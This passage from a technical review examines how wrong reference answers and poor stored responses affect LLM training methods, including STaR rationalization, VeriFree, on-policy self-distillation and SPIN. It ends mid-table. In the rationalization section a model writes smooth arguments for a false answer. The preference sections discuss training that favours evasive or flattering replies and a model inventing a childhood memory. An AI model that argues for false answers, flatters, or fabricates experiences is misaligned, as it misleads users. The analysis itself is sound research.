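| MATH-500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

The researchers argue that the wrong solutions beat the human ones mainly because a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Having Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17% to 20%. The last two columns are a better test of whether correctness matters, because the same model wrote both sets of solutions. In that comparison, training on wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 20 points on Countdown and by 3 or 4 on MATH-500 and MBPP, but did not lower it on GSM8K.

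The GSM8K result may overstate the value of training on wrong solutions. There were only 594 wrong solutions, and they came from problems that the larger model sometimes failed, while the right solutions came from a random selection of problems. The wrong solutions therefore probably cover harder problems, which may be more useful for training. Some solutions marked wrong may also be right, since the reference answer is sometimes wrong when a strong model appears to miss a grade-school problem.

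Most of these wrong solutions also contained much sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of them and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten solutions with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. To test the effect of removing the sound reasoning, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct solutions for training. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. The untrained model solved 12% without examples in its prompt. A reference solution with one mistake may therefore do little harm, but a reference answer that is only a wrong number has no sound steps to offset the error.

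Other experiments mostly agree, though some are weaker evidence than they seem. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 30.71% to 43.77% after copying only wrong solutions from a smaller model. This is weak evidence about the solutions, because the same model also improved with random rewards. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is more useful, since it scored 50.28% after training on wrong solutions and 53.53% after training on right ones. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3% for training on only the 421 right ones. But the filtered set was less than half the size, and the gap is only two problems on a 30-problem test.

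*Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) reports a contrary result. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions and then tested the model for social bias. Training on reasoning with wrong answers gave significantly worse results than training on reasoning with right answers, and training on a mixture gave results in between. Perhaps reasoning that ends in a wrong answer has fewer good steps to learn from when the question is about a short passage than when it requires a long calculation.

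A reference can also have a correct final answer but incorrect reasoning steps. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models trained on such references for question answering gave final answers about as good as those of models trained on correct reasoning, and better on one dataset. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, the reasoning steps they wrote were poor. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had taught them the correct answers and the incorrect steps separately.

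### Keeping only the solutions that match

Self-training methods such as rejection sampling apply SFT to the model's own solutions, keeping only those that match the reference answer. Wu, Li and Liu (*Progress or Regress?*, 2024) describe a version with 50 solutions per problem and define a solution as correct if it agrees with the dataset's answer. If that answer is wrong, this definition selects solutions that reach the same wrong answer.

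In the earlier balloon group, five rollouts end in 6, two in 9 and one in 14. Filtering with a key of 9 keeps the two that add the extra balloons and discards the five sound ones. GRPO would have made the sound solutions less likely by giving them negative advantages. Filtered SFT omits them, so their probability falls only as far as the wrong solutions displace them. The DPO variant of Wu and colleagues can penalize the sound solutions, because it pairs matching solutions with non-matching ones. With a wrong key, a solution ending in 9 would be the chosen response and one ending in 6 could be the rejected one.

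Taking many samples per problem also lets more wrong references affect training, because at least one sample is more likely to match them. If the policy gives the wrong reference answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one match is about 8% with eight samples and about 39% with 50.

The filter lets through some bad reasoning even when the key is right, since a model can reach the right answer by luck. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) trained LLaMA 13B on logic puzzles where guessing often succeeds. Two rounds of training on every solution with the right answer did not meaningfully improve accuracy, whereas training only on solutions whose steps a logic tool had certified raised it to as much as 86%. If the key is wrong and the question is clear, every solution the filter keeps must be unsound, because sound reasoning would have led to a different answer.

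### Rationalization with a wrong answer

Answer filtering teaches nothing about problems that the model never solves. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, added a step for these problems, which they call rationalization. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The model reads a few worked examples and writes its reasoning and answer for each problem.
2. If the answer matches the reference, the reasoning goes into the training set.
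3. If it doesn't, the model gets the problem again with the reference answer marked as correct, and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. If this second attempt ends in the reference answer, it goes into the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. SFT trains the original model on the combined set, and the next round begins.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. It made little difference on GSM8K (10.7% with it, 10.1% without), where it supplied only 0.5% of the training data.

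When the reference is wrong, step 3 prompts the model to justify a wrong answer. The model's most likely answer to the balloon problem is 6, which doesn't match the stored 9, so the model gets the problem again with 9 marked as correct. It might then write: "Jake came with 6 balloons. He got 3 more at the park, and those are his too. 6 + 3 = 9, so Jake brought 9 balloons to the park." The arithmetic is right and the argument reads smoothly. Because it ends in 9, STaR removes the hint and trains on it. Rationalization can therefore train the model on any wrong answer it can argue for, including those that answer filtering alone would exclude because the model wouldn't reach them without the hint.

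Like a difficulty filter, hints go disproportionately to questions with wrong keys. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and that the model solves 80% of the sound questions but never matches a wrong key. It then gets hints on the 190 sound questions it failed and on all 50 questions with wrong keys, so 21% of the hints are wrong.

No published experiment seems to have run this step on wrong answers and then measured the trained model, but there is evidence about what models write when they have to justify a wrong answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic student errors for testing tutoring software, so they gave Claude Sonnet 4 school problems with a student's wrong answer and asked for the reasoning behind it. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package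 held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4. The model wrote the right equation, solved it to get 10, and then subtracted 6 to reach 4, on the pretext that Julia had used 3 of her original spoons.

Another language model rated 67.3% of the model's 26,584 arguments as entirely typical of a seventh-grader. It gave 23.8% the lowest score, which was meant mainly for arguments that force the answer, as the spoon argument does, or that contain broken arithmetic. Both groups would pass STaR's filter, but a model would probably learn different things from them. Training on the balloon argument would teach it a misreading that it could apply to other word problems, while training on the spoon argument would teach it that a conclusion need not follow from the work above it. The proportions may not hold for STaR, because Ikram and colleagues asked for a mistake and told the model the right answer, while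 STaR presents the wrong answer as true.

Stronger models may give the right answer even when the reference is wrong. In a related test, Ikram and colleagues asked models to continue a student's flawed work without correcting it, and Claude Opus 4.6 still gave the right answer about 70% of the time. If a model did the same during rationalization, its answer would fail the check in step 4, and the wrong reference would have no effect.

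Reasoning written with the answer in view can be poor training material even if the answer is right, because the trained model has to work without the answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch by how much more certain a model becomes of each next token when it can see the answer. Telling the model not to reveal the answer made its reasoning depend more on the answer, although fewer words from the answer appeared in it. The researchers suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it.

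In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), student models trained on reasoning written without the answer stated the right answer within the first fifth of their own reasoning about 36% of the time. Students trained on reasoning written with the answer visible did so 45% to 49% of the time, and they wrote longer solutions and scored worse. A habit of naming an answer early and arguing toward it would be more harmful if some of the training examples contained arguments for false answers.

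Many later methods avoid the problem by omitting rationalization. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists five extensions of STaR that take more samples per problem instead. These methods can still train on reasoning that reaches a wrong reference answer, but they no longer have the model justify wrong references that it didn't reach on its own.

### Rewards based on the likelihood of the reference

Some newer methods reward a model's reasoning by how probable it makes the reference answer. Developers use them where answers are hard to check by rule, because a probability gives some credit to reasoning that would end in "Salma Hayek" when the reference is "Salma Hayek Pinault". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced one called VeriFree. The policy writes reasoning $z$, the program replaces whatever answer the policy was about to give with the stored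 answer $\tilde y$, and the reward is the probability of that answer:

$$R(z)=\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,z)$$

On average this equals an exact-match reward. A policy that has written $z$ will go on to answer $\tilde y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,z)$, so the expected value of a reward that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise is the same number. VeriFree calculates the average instead of sampling an answer and checking it. Its gradient has two parts:

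$$\nabla J=\mathbb E_{z}\Big[R(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+R(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the stored answer likely. The second is reward-weighted SFT on the stored answer, which is placed after the policy's own reasoning.

Suppose the key for the balloon problem gives 9, an answer the policy almost never produces. Of eight rollouts, seven reason correctly and give 9 a probability of one in a million. The eighth is muddled about which balloons came from where, and gives 9 a probability of one in a thousand. With an exact-match reward, all eight rollouts earn zero in about 999 groups out of 1,000, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. VeriFree uses the probabilities themselves as rewards, so the eight rewards are never all equal. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average of the other seven,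 which is about +0.001 for the muddled reasoning and −0.00014 for each sound one. The update therefore favours the muddled reasoning every time, even if the policy never answers 9.

But the effect is tiny. An actual match would have had an advantage of 1, so VeriFree makes updates a thousandth of the size about a thousand times as often, as it must for the two methods to be equal on average. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model learns nothing from VeriFree when it has almost no chance of producing the reference. So for plain VeriFree, an inactive wrong reference is nearly as harmless as it is in exact-match training.

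Two common changes remove this protection. The first is dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. The eight rewards take only two values, so the advantages become +2.65 and −0.38, just as they would if the muddled rollout had matched an ordinary key. Every group now produces a full-strength update, whereas before only one in a thousand did.

The other change is to use the logarithm of the probability as the reward, as *GeneralThinker* (2026) does. If the reference becomes less likely after every rollout by the same factor $c$, then

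$$\log\big(c\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,z_i)\big)=\log c+\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,z_i)$$

and $\log c$ disappears when the algorithm subtracts the average. Only the ratios between rollouts matter. In the example, the muddled reasoning makes 9 a thousand times likelier than the sound reasoning does, which gives it an advantage of about +6.9. The advantage would be the same if both probabilities were a trillion times smaller.

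Suppose a misprint changes the reference answer from 6 to 60. No sensible argument leads to 60, but vague reasoning can still make it more probable than clear reasoning does. If clear reasoning gives 6 a probability of 99.9% and vague reasoning gives it 50%, the probability left for all other answers is 500 times larger after the vague reasoning. The probability of 60 will probably be higher too, so the logarithmic reward would tend to favour reasoning that leaves the policy unsure.

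The logarithm also gives the SFT part of the gradient a weight of 1 for every rollout, which Zhou and colleagues criticise in two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO. If the reasoning ends in "a total of 7 apples" and the reference is 6, these methods still train the policy to answer 6 after that reasoning. When the reference is wrong, they can train the policy to give a wrong answer after correct reasoning, such as answering 9 after correctly concluding that Jake brought 6 balloons. VeriFree would give the SFT term in this example a weight of one in a million.

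Developers have good reasons to use the logarithm anyway. The probability of a reference several sentences long is so close to zero that a model trained with VeriFree learns nothing from it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on mathematics problems and on tasks with long answers, and only the logarithmic reward worked well on both. On long answers, it also made the model's reasoning very short for the rest of training, which from then on was mostly SFT. A flawed long reference would then affect the policy much as it does in ordinary copying.

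*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them. Two other features of the method may limit the damage from wrong references. First, it subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning and sets negative results to zero. Sound reasoning usually makes a wrong answer less likely, so a group of sound rollouts would mostly earn zeros. Second, it drops prompts whose rewards vary little within a group, which would remove many of the prompts where this happens. Neither feature helps if the reasoning in some rollouts supports the wrong answer.

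These consequences follow from the formulas, and no published experiment seems to have tested a likelihood reward on deliberately wrong references. VeriFree's good results come from fairly clean data, since Zhou and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to remove noisy items and kept only answers shorter than seven tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward in *RLPR* agreed with human judgements better than a rule-based or a model-based verifier did, but this too doesn't show what happens when the reference is false, because it concerns how well a reward measures agreement with the reference.

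### Which wrong references affect each method

The table compares the methods on a question that the policy can answer correctly but whose key is wrong.

| Method | What the wrong reference changes | Must the policy produce the wrong answer unaided? | What happens to the policy's sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The text learned | No | Training never samples it |
| Answer filtering | The solutions kept | Yes, at least once | The filter discards it |
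| Rationalization | The solutions kept, including new ones written to fit | No, but it must do so with the hint | A false argument replaces it |
| VeriFree | The reasoning rewarded | No, but the effect shrinks with the answer's probability | It becomes slightly less likely |
| Logarithmic reward | The reasoning rewarded and the answer learned after it | No | It becomes less likely, and the wrong answer follows it |

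A dataset can therefore be safe for one method and harmful for another. Misprints and badly extracted answers are mostly inactive under GRPO, but a developer who reuses the same data for SFT, or with a logarithmic reward, trains on all of these errors. Developers have to measure the acceptable share of wrong keys again for each method, and nearly all existing measurements come from training with an answer key.

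## Self-distillation with the reference in the teacher's prompt

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) resembles rationalization in STaR, because in both a copy of the model reads the reference solution. In OPSD, however, this copy, the teacher, only scores text that the student wrote without the reference, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher frozen as the model was before training, and cut the student's rollouts off at 1,024 tokens. Of the three divergences they tried, forward KL worked best. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the student gives it $p(v)$, the loss at that position is

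$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

and the update changes each token's score in proportion to $q(v)-p(v)$.

### How a wrong reference reaches the student

A wrong reference affects the student only if it changes the teacher's probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student has reasoned correctly about the balloon problem and is about to state the answer, giving 6 a probability of 95% and 9 a probability of 4%. A teacher with the wrong solution in its prompt might give 6 40% and 9 59%. The update then pushes the student toward 9. The reference could also do harm earlier in the rollout, for example by raising the teacher's probability of a plus sign after "Jake brought 6 balloons". If the teacher relies on its own reasoning instead of the reference, the reference does no harm. No rollout has to match the reference, so even references that would be inactive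 under GRPO can influence the student.

Zhao and colleagues cap each token's term in the sum to keep style from dominating it. They found that a few stylistic tokens, such as the connecting words in reasoning, produced much larger losses than mathematical tokens. The cap also removes the push toward 9 in the example. The term for 9 is about 1.6, far above the cap of 0.05 that later studies commonly use, and a capped term is a constant, so it no longer affects the update. The cap would also block a large correction from a right reference.

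### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the reference has to be correct. They had a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, write three solutions to each training problem, and used a language model to compare the final answers with the dataset's. They kept only problems with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, so that every run could use the same problems and differ only in the solutions.

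The students were Qwen3-4B for text problems and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct for mathematics problems with images. The table shows the percentage-point change in average accuracy from starting scores of 61.10% on text tests and 62.38% on vision-language tests.

| Method | Solutions used | Text | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | Expert's, right | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| OPSD | Expert's, wrong | +1.95 | +2.98 |
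| SFT | Expert's, right | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| SFT | Expert's, wrong | +0.56 | +0.93 |
| OPSD | Student's own, right | +0.83 | +1.02 |

The gains on text are identical partly by coincidence, since wrong solutions led to scores about 2 points higher than right ones on AIME 2025 and 2.5 points lower on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Each of the three text tests has only 30 problems, so a real difference of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. Most of the 0.7-point gap on the five vision-language tests comes from one of them, WeMath.

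The vision-language gains were largest on problems that the expert had solved and the untrained student had not. On these problems, OPSD added 11.8 points with correct solutions and 11.1 with incorrect ones, while SFT added 5.3 and 2.1. This fits the earlier point that SFT teaches the model the errors in a text along with its sound steps.

Only the vision-language half of the study supports the claim that SFT needs correct solutions more than OPSD does. In the text half, SFT on right solutions did much more harm than SFT on wrong ones, and Radevski and colleagues acknowledge that something other than correctness must be involved. The style of the solutions may be a factor. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly, and the expert wrote its solutions without thinking mode, while the student could use it in the tests. Zhao and colleagues found that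 SFT on concise solutions shortened a model's reasoning and lowered its accuracy. That could explain why right solutions did harm, but not why wrong solutions did much less.

Some of the solutions labeled wrong may also be right, because the text problems came from DeepScaleR, and Zhu and Kang found that its stored answers are sometimes incomplete. Any such mistakes would reduce the real difference between the two sets of solutions.

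### What the teacher's signal contains

To find out why correctness mattered so little, Radevski and colleagues examined the teacher's probabilities before any training. For each of 500 problems, they took one student rollout and had the teacher score it several times, with a different solution in its prompt each time. For each solution, they computed the update direction, $q-p$, at every token. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The signal is the average loss per token.

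| Solution the teacher reads | Signal, vision-language | Cosine, vision-language | Signal, text | Cosine, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right solution | 0.15 | – | 0.19 | – |
| A second right solution | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| A wrong solution | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| The first, with its answer swapped for a wrong one | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| A right solution to another problem | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

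On the vision-language problems, replacing one correct solution with another lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.77, and using a wrong solution instead lowers it by only a further 0.05. The choice of solution in the teacher's prompt therefore affects the cosine more than the solution's correctness does.

The answer-swapped solution resembles a common dataset error, in which the working is sound and only the stored result is wrong. Swapping the answer hardly changes the overall update. Radevski and colleagues attribute this to the final answer's small share of the loss, as it makes up 2.3% of the tokens in vision-language rollouts and 0.7% in text rollouts. Unlike SFT, OPSD uses the solution to score the student's own text, most of which comes before any answer.

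This can't be the whole explanation. Even on the answer tokens, the swapped solution gave a cosine of 0.88 for vision-language problems and 0.93 for text. The teacher apparently did not adopt the wrong answer. By that point its context also includes the student's own working, which may favour a different answer, and some of the tokens in that span are only formatting.

In the text experiment, the answer had little chance to matter in any case, because 69% of rollouts reached the 1,024-token limit before stating one. A solution to the balloon problem would finish well within that limit, and the answer would make up a larger share of it. Longer rollouts would be an obvious way to test harder problems, but they can harm OPSD for other reasons. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) switched the student from short direct answers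 to long rollouts in thinking mode, and OPSD went from improving performance to reducing it in both model families they tried.

The wrong solutions were probably close to correct too, since the expert had solved every one of these problems at least once. Radevski and colleagues tested only mathematics, using one model family and students with 4 billion parameters. Their conclusion that developers no longer need to check expert solutions goes further than the experiment, which used the dataset's answers to exclude every problem the expert always got wrong.

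### Whether the gain comes from the reference

Right and wrong references would also produce equal gains if the student learned little from either. This may have happened in the text experiment, because the student answered directly while the teacher's prompt put it in thinking mode, so the two copies of the model would disagree even without a reference. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), an untrained model averages 18.4% on five competition tests when it answers directly and 62.5% in thinking mode. A student could therefore gain a lot just by learning to respond as the teacher does in thinking mode, without learning anything from the reference. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) takes this view in its full title, which calls such teachers "thinking switches".

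In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) compared training with and without the correct reference in the teacher's prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a teacher in thinking mode, then tested the answers the trained model gave without thinking first. Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 59.4% with the reference and to 60.3% without it. After training on science problems, the two averages differed by 0.1 points. The reference improved smaller models' scores on several mathematics tests, but it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores on all three science tests.

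The thinking switch cannot explain all the gains, because some remain when both copies answer directly. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, trained Qwen3-4B this way and varied the text in the teacher's prompt. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| What the teacher reads besides the problem | Accuracy after training |
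|---|---|
| Right solution to the same problem | 23.1 |
| Right final answer only | 15.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| The same algebra example every time | 28.5 |
| That example with an error that changes its answer | 29.6 |
| A worked solution to 1+1 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

The untrained model scored 18.7%. A solution to a different problem therefore worked at least as well as the reference, and an error in that solution did no visible harm. The teacher's prompt described the example as coming from another problem and not as a hint, so the teacher had no reason to adopt the example's answer. A substantial worked example, unlike a trivial one, seems to lead the teacher to reason in a useful way.

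These results come from one training run per row, and the row for "nothing" suggests a problem with the whole set-up. In that row the teacher and student start out identical, so training should not change the student, yet its accuracy collapsed. The cap on the loss may be the cause. If both copies give two tokens 50% each, a student that moves to 100% on one of them lowers the capped loss from 0 to about −0.30. The procedure can therefore reward a student for moving away from its teacher, and some contexts may do well in the table partly because they prevent this.

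Shrestha and Tessier also found that unrelated solutions worked better than correct ones when neither copy of Qwen3-8B used thinking mode. Average mathematics accuracy was 67.6% with solutions to other problems and 59.5% with the correct solutions. But the results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, direct answers were 0.9 points worse after 60 steps with the same combination of modes, while answers in thinking mode improved by 2.3 points.

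In other experiments, the content of the reference did matter. Zhang and colleagues replaced two kinds of reference with text of the same length about another problem, and accuracy fell by about 2 points in both cases. They also tested giving the teacher only a final answer. On problems like those in training, the student gained 2.4 points with the right answer, 1.7 with another problem's answer and 1.8 with no reference. The differences are small, but a wrong answer on its own clearly did no serious harm.

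*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the reference's content had a larger effect. Its references are the model's own unverified majority-vote solutions. Giving the teacher only the majority answer, or a solution to a different problem, produced about a third of the full gain in each case. Reasoning about the actual problem accounted for most of the rest.

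Radevski and colleagues' mismatched solutions help to reconcile these findings. On text problems, an unrelated solution produced about half the normal signal, in a fairly similar direction, which means that much of the training came from the prompt. On vision-language problems, where neither copy used a thinking prompt, an unrelated solution produced about a quarter of the normal signal, in a quite different direction. The expert's solutions also raised accuracy on these problems far more than the student's own did. The vision-language result is therefore better evidence about wrong references, because the student learned from the content of the solutions. It still lost only 0.7 points when they were wrong.

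### Partial and alternative references

If the student needs the reasoning more than the answer, a teacher might do well with only part of the reference. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, always kept the answer but cut off the reasoning at different points. Qwen3-1.7B scored 57.44% on AIME 2024 when the teacher's prompt included half the reasoning and 57.20% when it included all of it. With 12 attempts at each of 30 problems, that gap is less than one correct answer, which suggests that the second half of the reasoning adds little but doesn't show that leaving it out is better. A version that adjusted the amount of reasoning during training reached 59.17%.

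Zhang and colleagues instead kept the opening of a long solution and removed the later reasoning and the answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Errors in the reasoning also seem to matter little when the answer is right. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verified reasoning with unverified reasoning from a stronger model, and scores on three mathematics tests differed by at most 0.4 points.

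A complete reference can even do harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of OPSD, reports that giving the teacher extra information has lowered the accuracy of thinking models by as much as 17% in relative terms. It argues that the risk grows with how much the information presupposes the solution. The student may memorise such information because it can't work it out for itself.

Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, found that the teacher's predictions could change sharply when they replaced one valid solution with another and kept the problem and the student's text fixed. In one example, only one token was among the five most likely next tokens under both solutions. Their remedy is to hide a random part of the reference, repeat this four times and average the teacher's predictions. This made the targets depend less on the choice of reference for 80.4% of 500 problems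 and raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 64.8% to 66.1%.

This measurement is compatible with the cosine of 0.89 between two right solutions in Radevski and colleagues' text experiment, because an average over all tokens can be high even when a few positions disagree completely. Those positions may be where a solution chooses its method. A wrong reference that changes the method there could do more damage than its average cosine suggests.

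### References that are wrong throughout, and preference tasks

None of these experiments trained a student on references that argue for a false answer throughout. Solutions to other problems come closest, but a teacher can easily identify them as irrelevant. A fluent argument that Jake brought 9 balloons concerns the right problem, and could shift the teacher's predictions from the first step. The effect would probably be greater on problems the model can't solve by itself, because the teacher would be less likely to detect the error.

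The effect of errors that recur across a dataset, such as BIRD's missing DISTINCT, is also untested. These errors would all push the student in the same direction, whereas the expert's mistakes were probably varied, so their effects could partly cancel.

Tasks with short answers would be a harder test, since the answer makes up more of the rollout. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions, programming and software tool use in *UniSD*. In one robustness test, they flipped the right answers shown to the teacher in some examples, and two of their methods stayed within 0.8 points of their accuracy with clean data. Another method has the teacher read a right and a wrong answer in turn, and trains the student to stay closer to the predictions made with the right answer than to those made with the wrong one. This method improved on the untrained model in all six tests, which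 suggests that right and wrong references give distinguishable signals on such tasks.

The results provide even less evidence about undesirable references. An evasive, flattering or long-winded response is flawed throughout, whereas the error in a mathematics solution may be confined to a few tokens near the end. A teacher with the Austria reply ("Possibly. Can I ask some questions?") in its prompt might favour hedging from the student's first word. Zhang and colleagues found that the teacher's and student's predictions differ most near the start of a response, and Zhao and colleagues had to cap the loss because style dominated it. OPSD may therefore transfer a reference's undesirable style more readily than its incorrect answer.

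## Training toward an undesirable response in preference tasks

SPIN, the self-play method of Chen and colleagues, always labels the stored response as preferred over the model's own, so when the stored response is worse, it trains the model toward the worse response.

### Self-play fine-tuning and its ceiling

SPIN runs in rounds. In round $t$ the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to each prompt, and training minimises

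$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)}{\pi_t(y^\star\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^\star$ is the stored response. This is the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference policy and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The new model then writes the rejected responses for the next round.

Chen and colleagues prove that a model whose responses have the same distribution as the dataset's, $p_{\text{data}}$, already minimises this loss. For any other model, there is some $\lambda$ at which training would still change it. If each round reaches the exact minimum, the next model is

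$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This formula favours responses that are more common in the dataset than in the model's output, regardless of their quality. Suppose a model answers requests for advice evasively 20% of the time, but 70% of the stored responses are evasive. With $\lambda=2$, three exact updates would raise the model's rate to 43%, 57% and then 64%, and further rounds would bring it close to 70%. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first update would overshoot to 96%. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, so the changes would be smaller but in the same direction.

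Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits the model's performance. The target is the whole distribution of stored responses, so a model that reached it would match their average quality, not the quality of the best ones. They call the target human-generated, but their experiments used UltraChat, a set of dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models, so the limit was the average quality of an older chatbot's responses.

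The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, was still below that ceiling. Over four rounds, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains then shrank toward zero, as expected if the model was approaching its target. More SFT on the same data added less than a point.

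Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, found much smaller gains from SPIN than Chen and colleagues did, using a similar Zephyr model and a smaller sample of UltraChat. The average score rose from 58.7 to 59.6 in the first round, then fell back to 58.6 by the third. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues report an improvement of over 10% in the first round, while Yang and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 31.8% to 28.9%. The papers score some benchmarks differently, but that is unlikely to explain opposite results on the same arithmetic test. SPIN's benefits seem to depend heavily on the training set-up.

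### Which pairs pull hardest

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how much each pair affects the model. Let $m=\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]$ be the pair's margin, which is positive when training has moved the policy toward the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

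The bracket sets the direction of the update and $\sigma(-m)$ sets its weight, which is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero and 0.12 at +2. A pair whose label conflicts with the model's ranking at a margin of −2 therefore gets about seven times the weight of one whose label matches it at +2. The extra weight helps when the label is right, because the model has most to learn from such pairs, but it does harm when the label is wrong.

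At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every margin is zero and all pairs have equal weight. As the model learns what the correctly labelled pairs have in common, their margins rise and those of the mislabelled pairs fall, which gives the mislabelled pairs more weight than the rest. For example, if 20% of pairs are mislabelled and have a margin of −2, while the others have a margin of +2, the mislabelled pairs account for 65% of the total weight. The model can fit these pairs only by memorising them or by losing some of what it learned from the others.

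In a single DPO run, a preference pair has less effect once the model has learned it. SPIN restores this effect in every round, because the new reference policy resets all margins to zero and the rejected responses are new. If a model already writes better responses than the dataset contains, each round would push it away from its own responses at full strength.

Because the gradient subtracts one response's term from the other's, features shared by both responses mostly cancel. A pair does little to change how much the model flatters the user if both responses flatter, but it teaches the model to flatter more if only the chosen one does. The model learns from the Austria pair to hedge instead of echoing the user's question, but learns nothing directly about giving advice, because neither response contains any.

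### Relabelling pairs by quality

To find out how often SPIN ranks the worse response higher, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the stored response and the model's response to each prompt. It gave each response a score from 0 to 100 for relevance, clarity, accuracy and completeness, without explanation. In every round, about 30% of the model's responses scored at least as high as the stored ones. That includes ties, so the share of pairs in the wrong order is somewhat lower.

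Some of the stored responses are plainly bad. For example, one prompt asks for a paraphrase of a sentence, and the stored response just turns the request back into a question. Other cases are less clear. One prompt asks about childhood visits to a science museum. The stored response explains that it cannot experience things or go to places, while the model's response describes a memory of a life-sized solar system with planets it could touch. The paper lists the invented memory as the better response, which is reasonable if the user wanted creative writing. But if the question was sincere, the stored response is the honest one.

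Yang and colleagues' method, DNPO, relabels the responses in each preference pair. After an initial round of ordinary SPIN, GPT-4o-mini scores the stored and generated responses before each round, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response, with ties going to the stored one. DNPO also adds trainable noise to the reference policy's predictions for the rejected response, which shrinks the margin. Yang and colleagues argue that stored responses start out so much more or less likely than generated ones that the loss leaves the model little to learn. This explanation is doubtful, because any such gap cancels out at the start of a round, when the policy and the reference policy are the same. The noise may still help later in the round by keeping each pair's weight in the training update from fading.

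The table shows the Zephyr model's average benchmark score in per cent when the researchers added each part to SPIN.

| Round | SPIN alone | With relabelling | With noise | With both |
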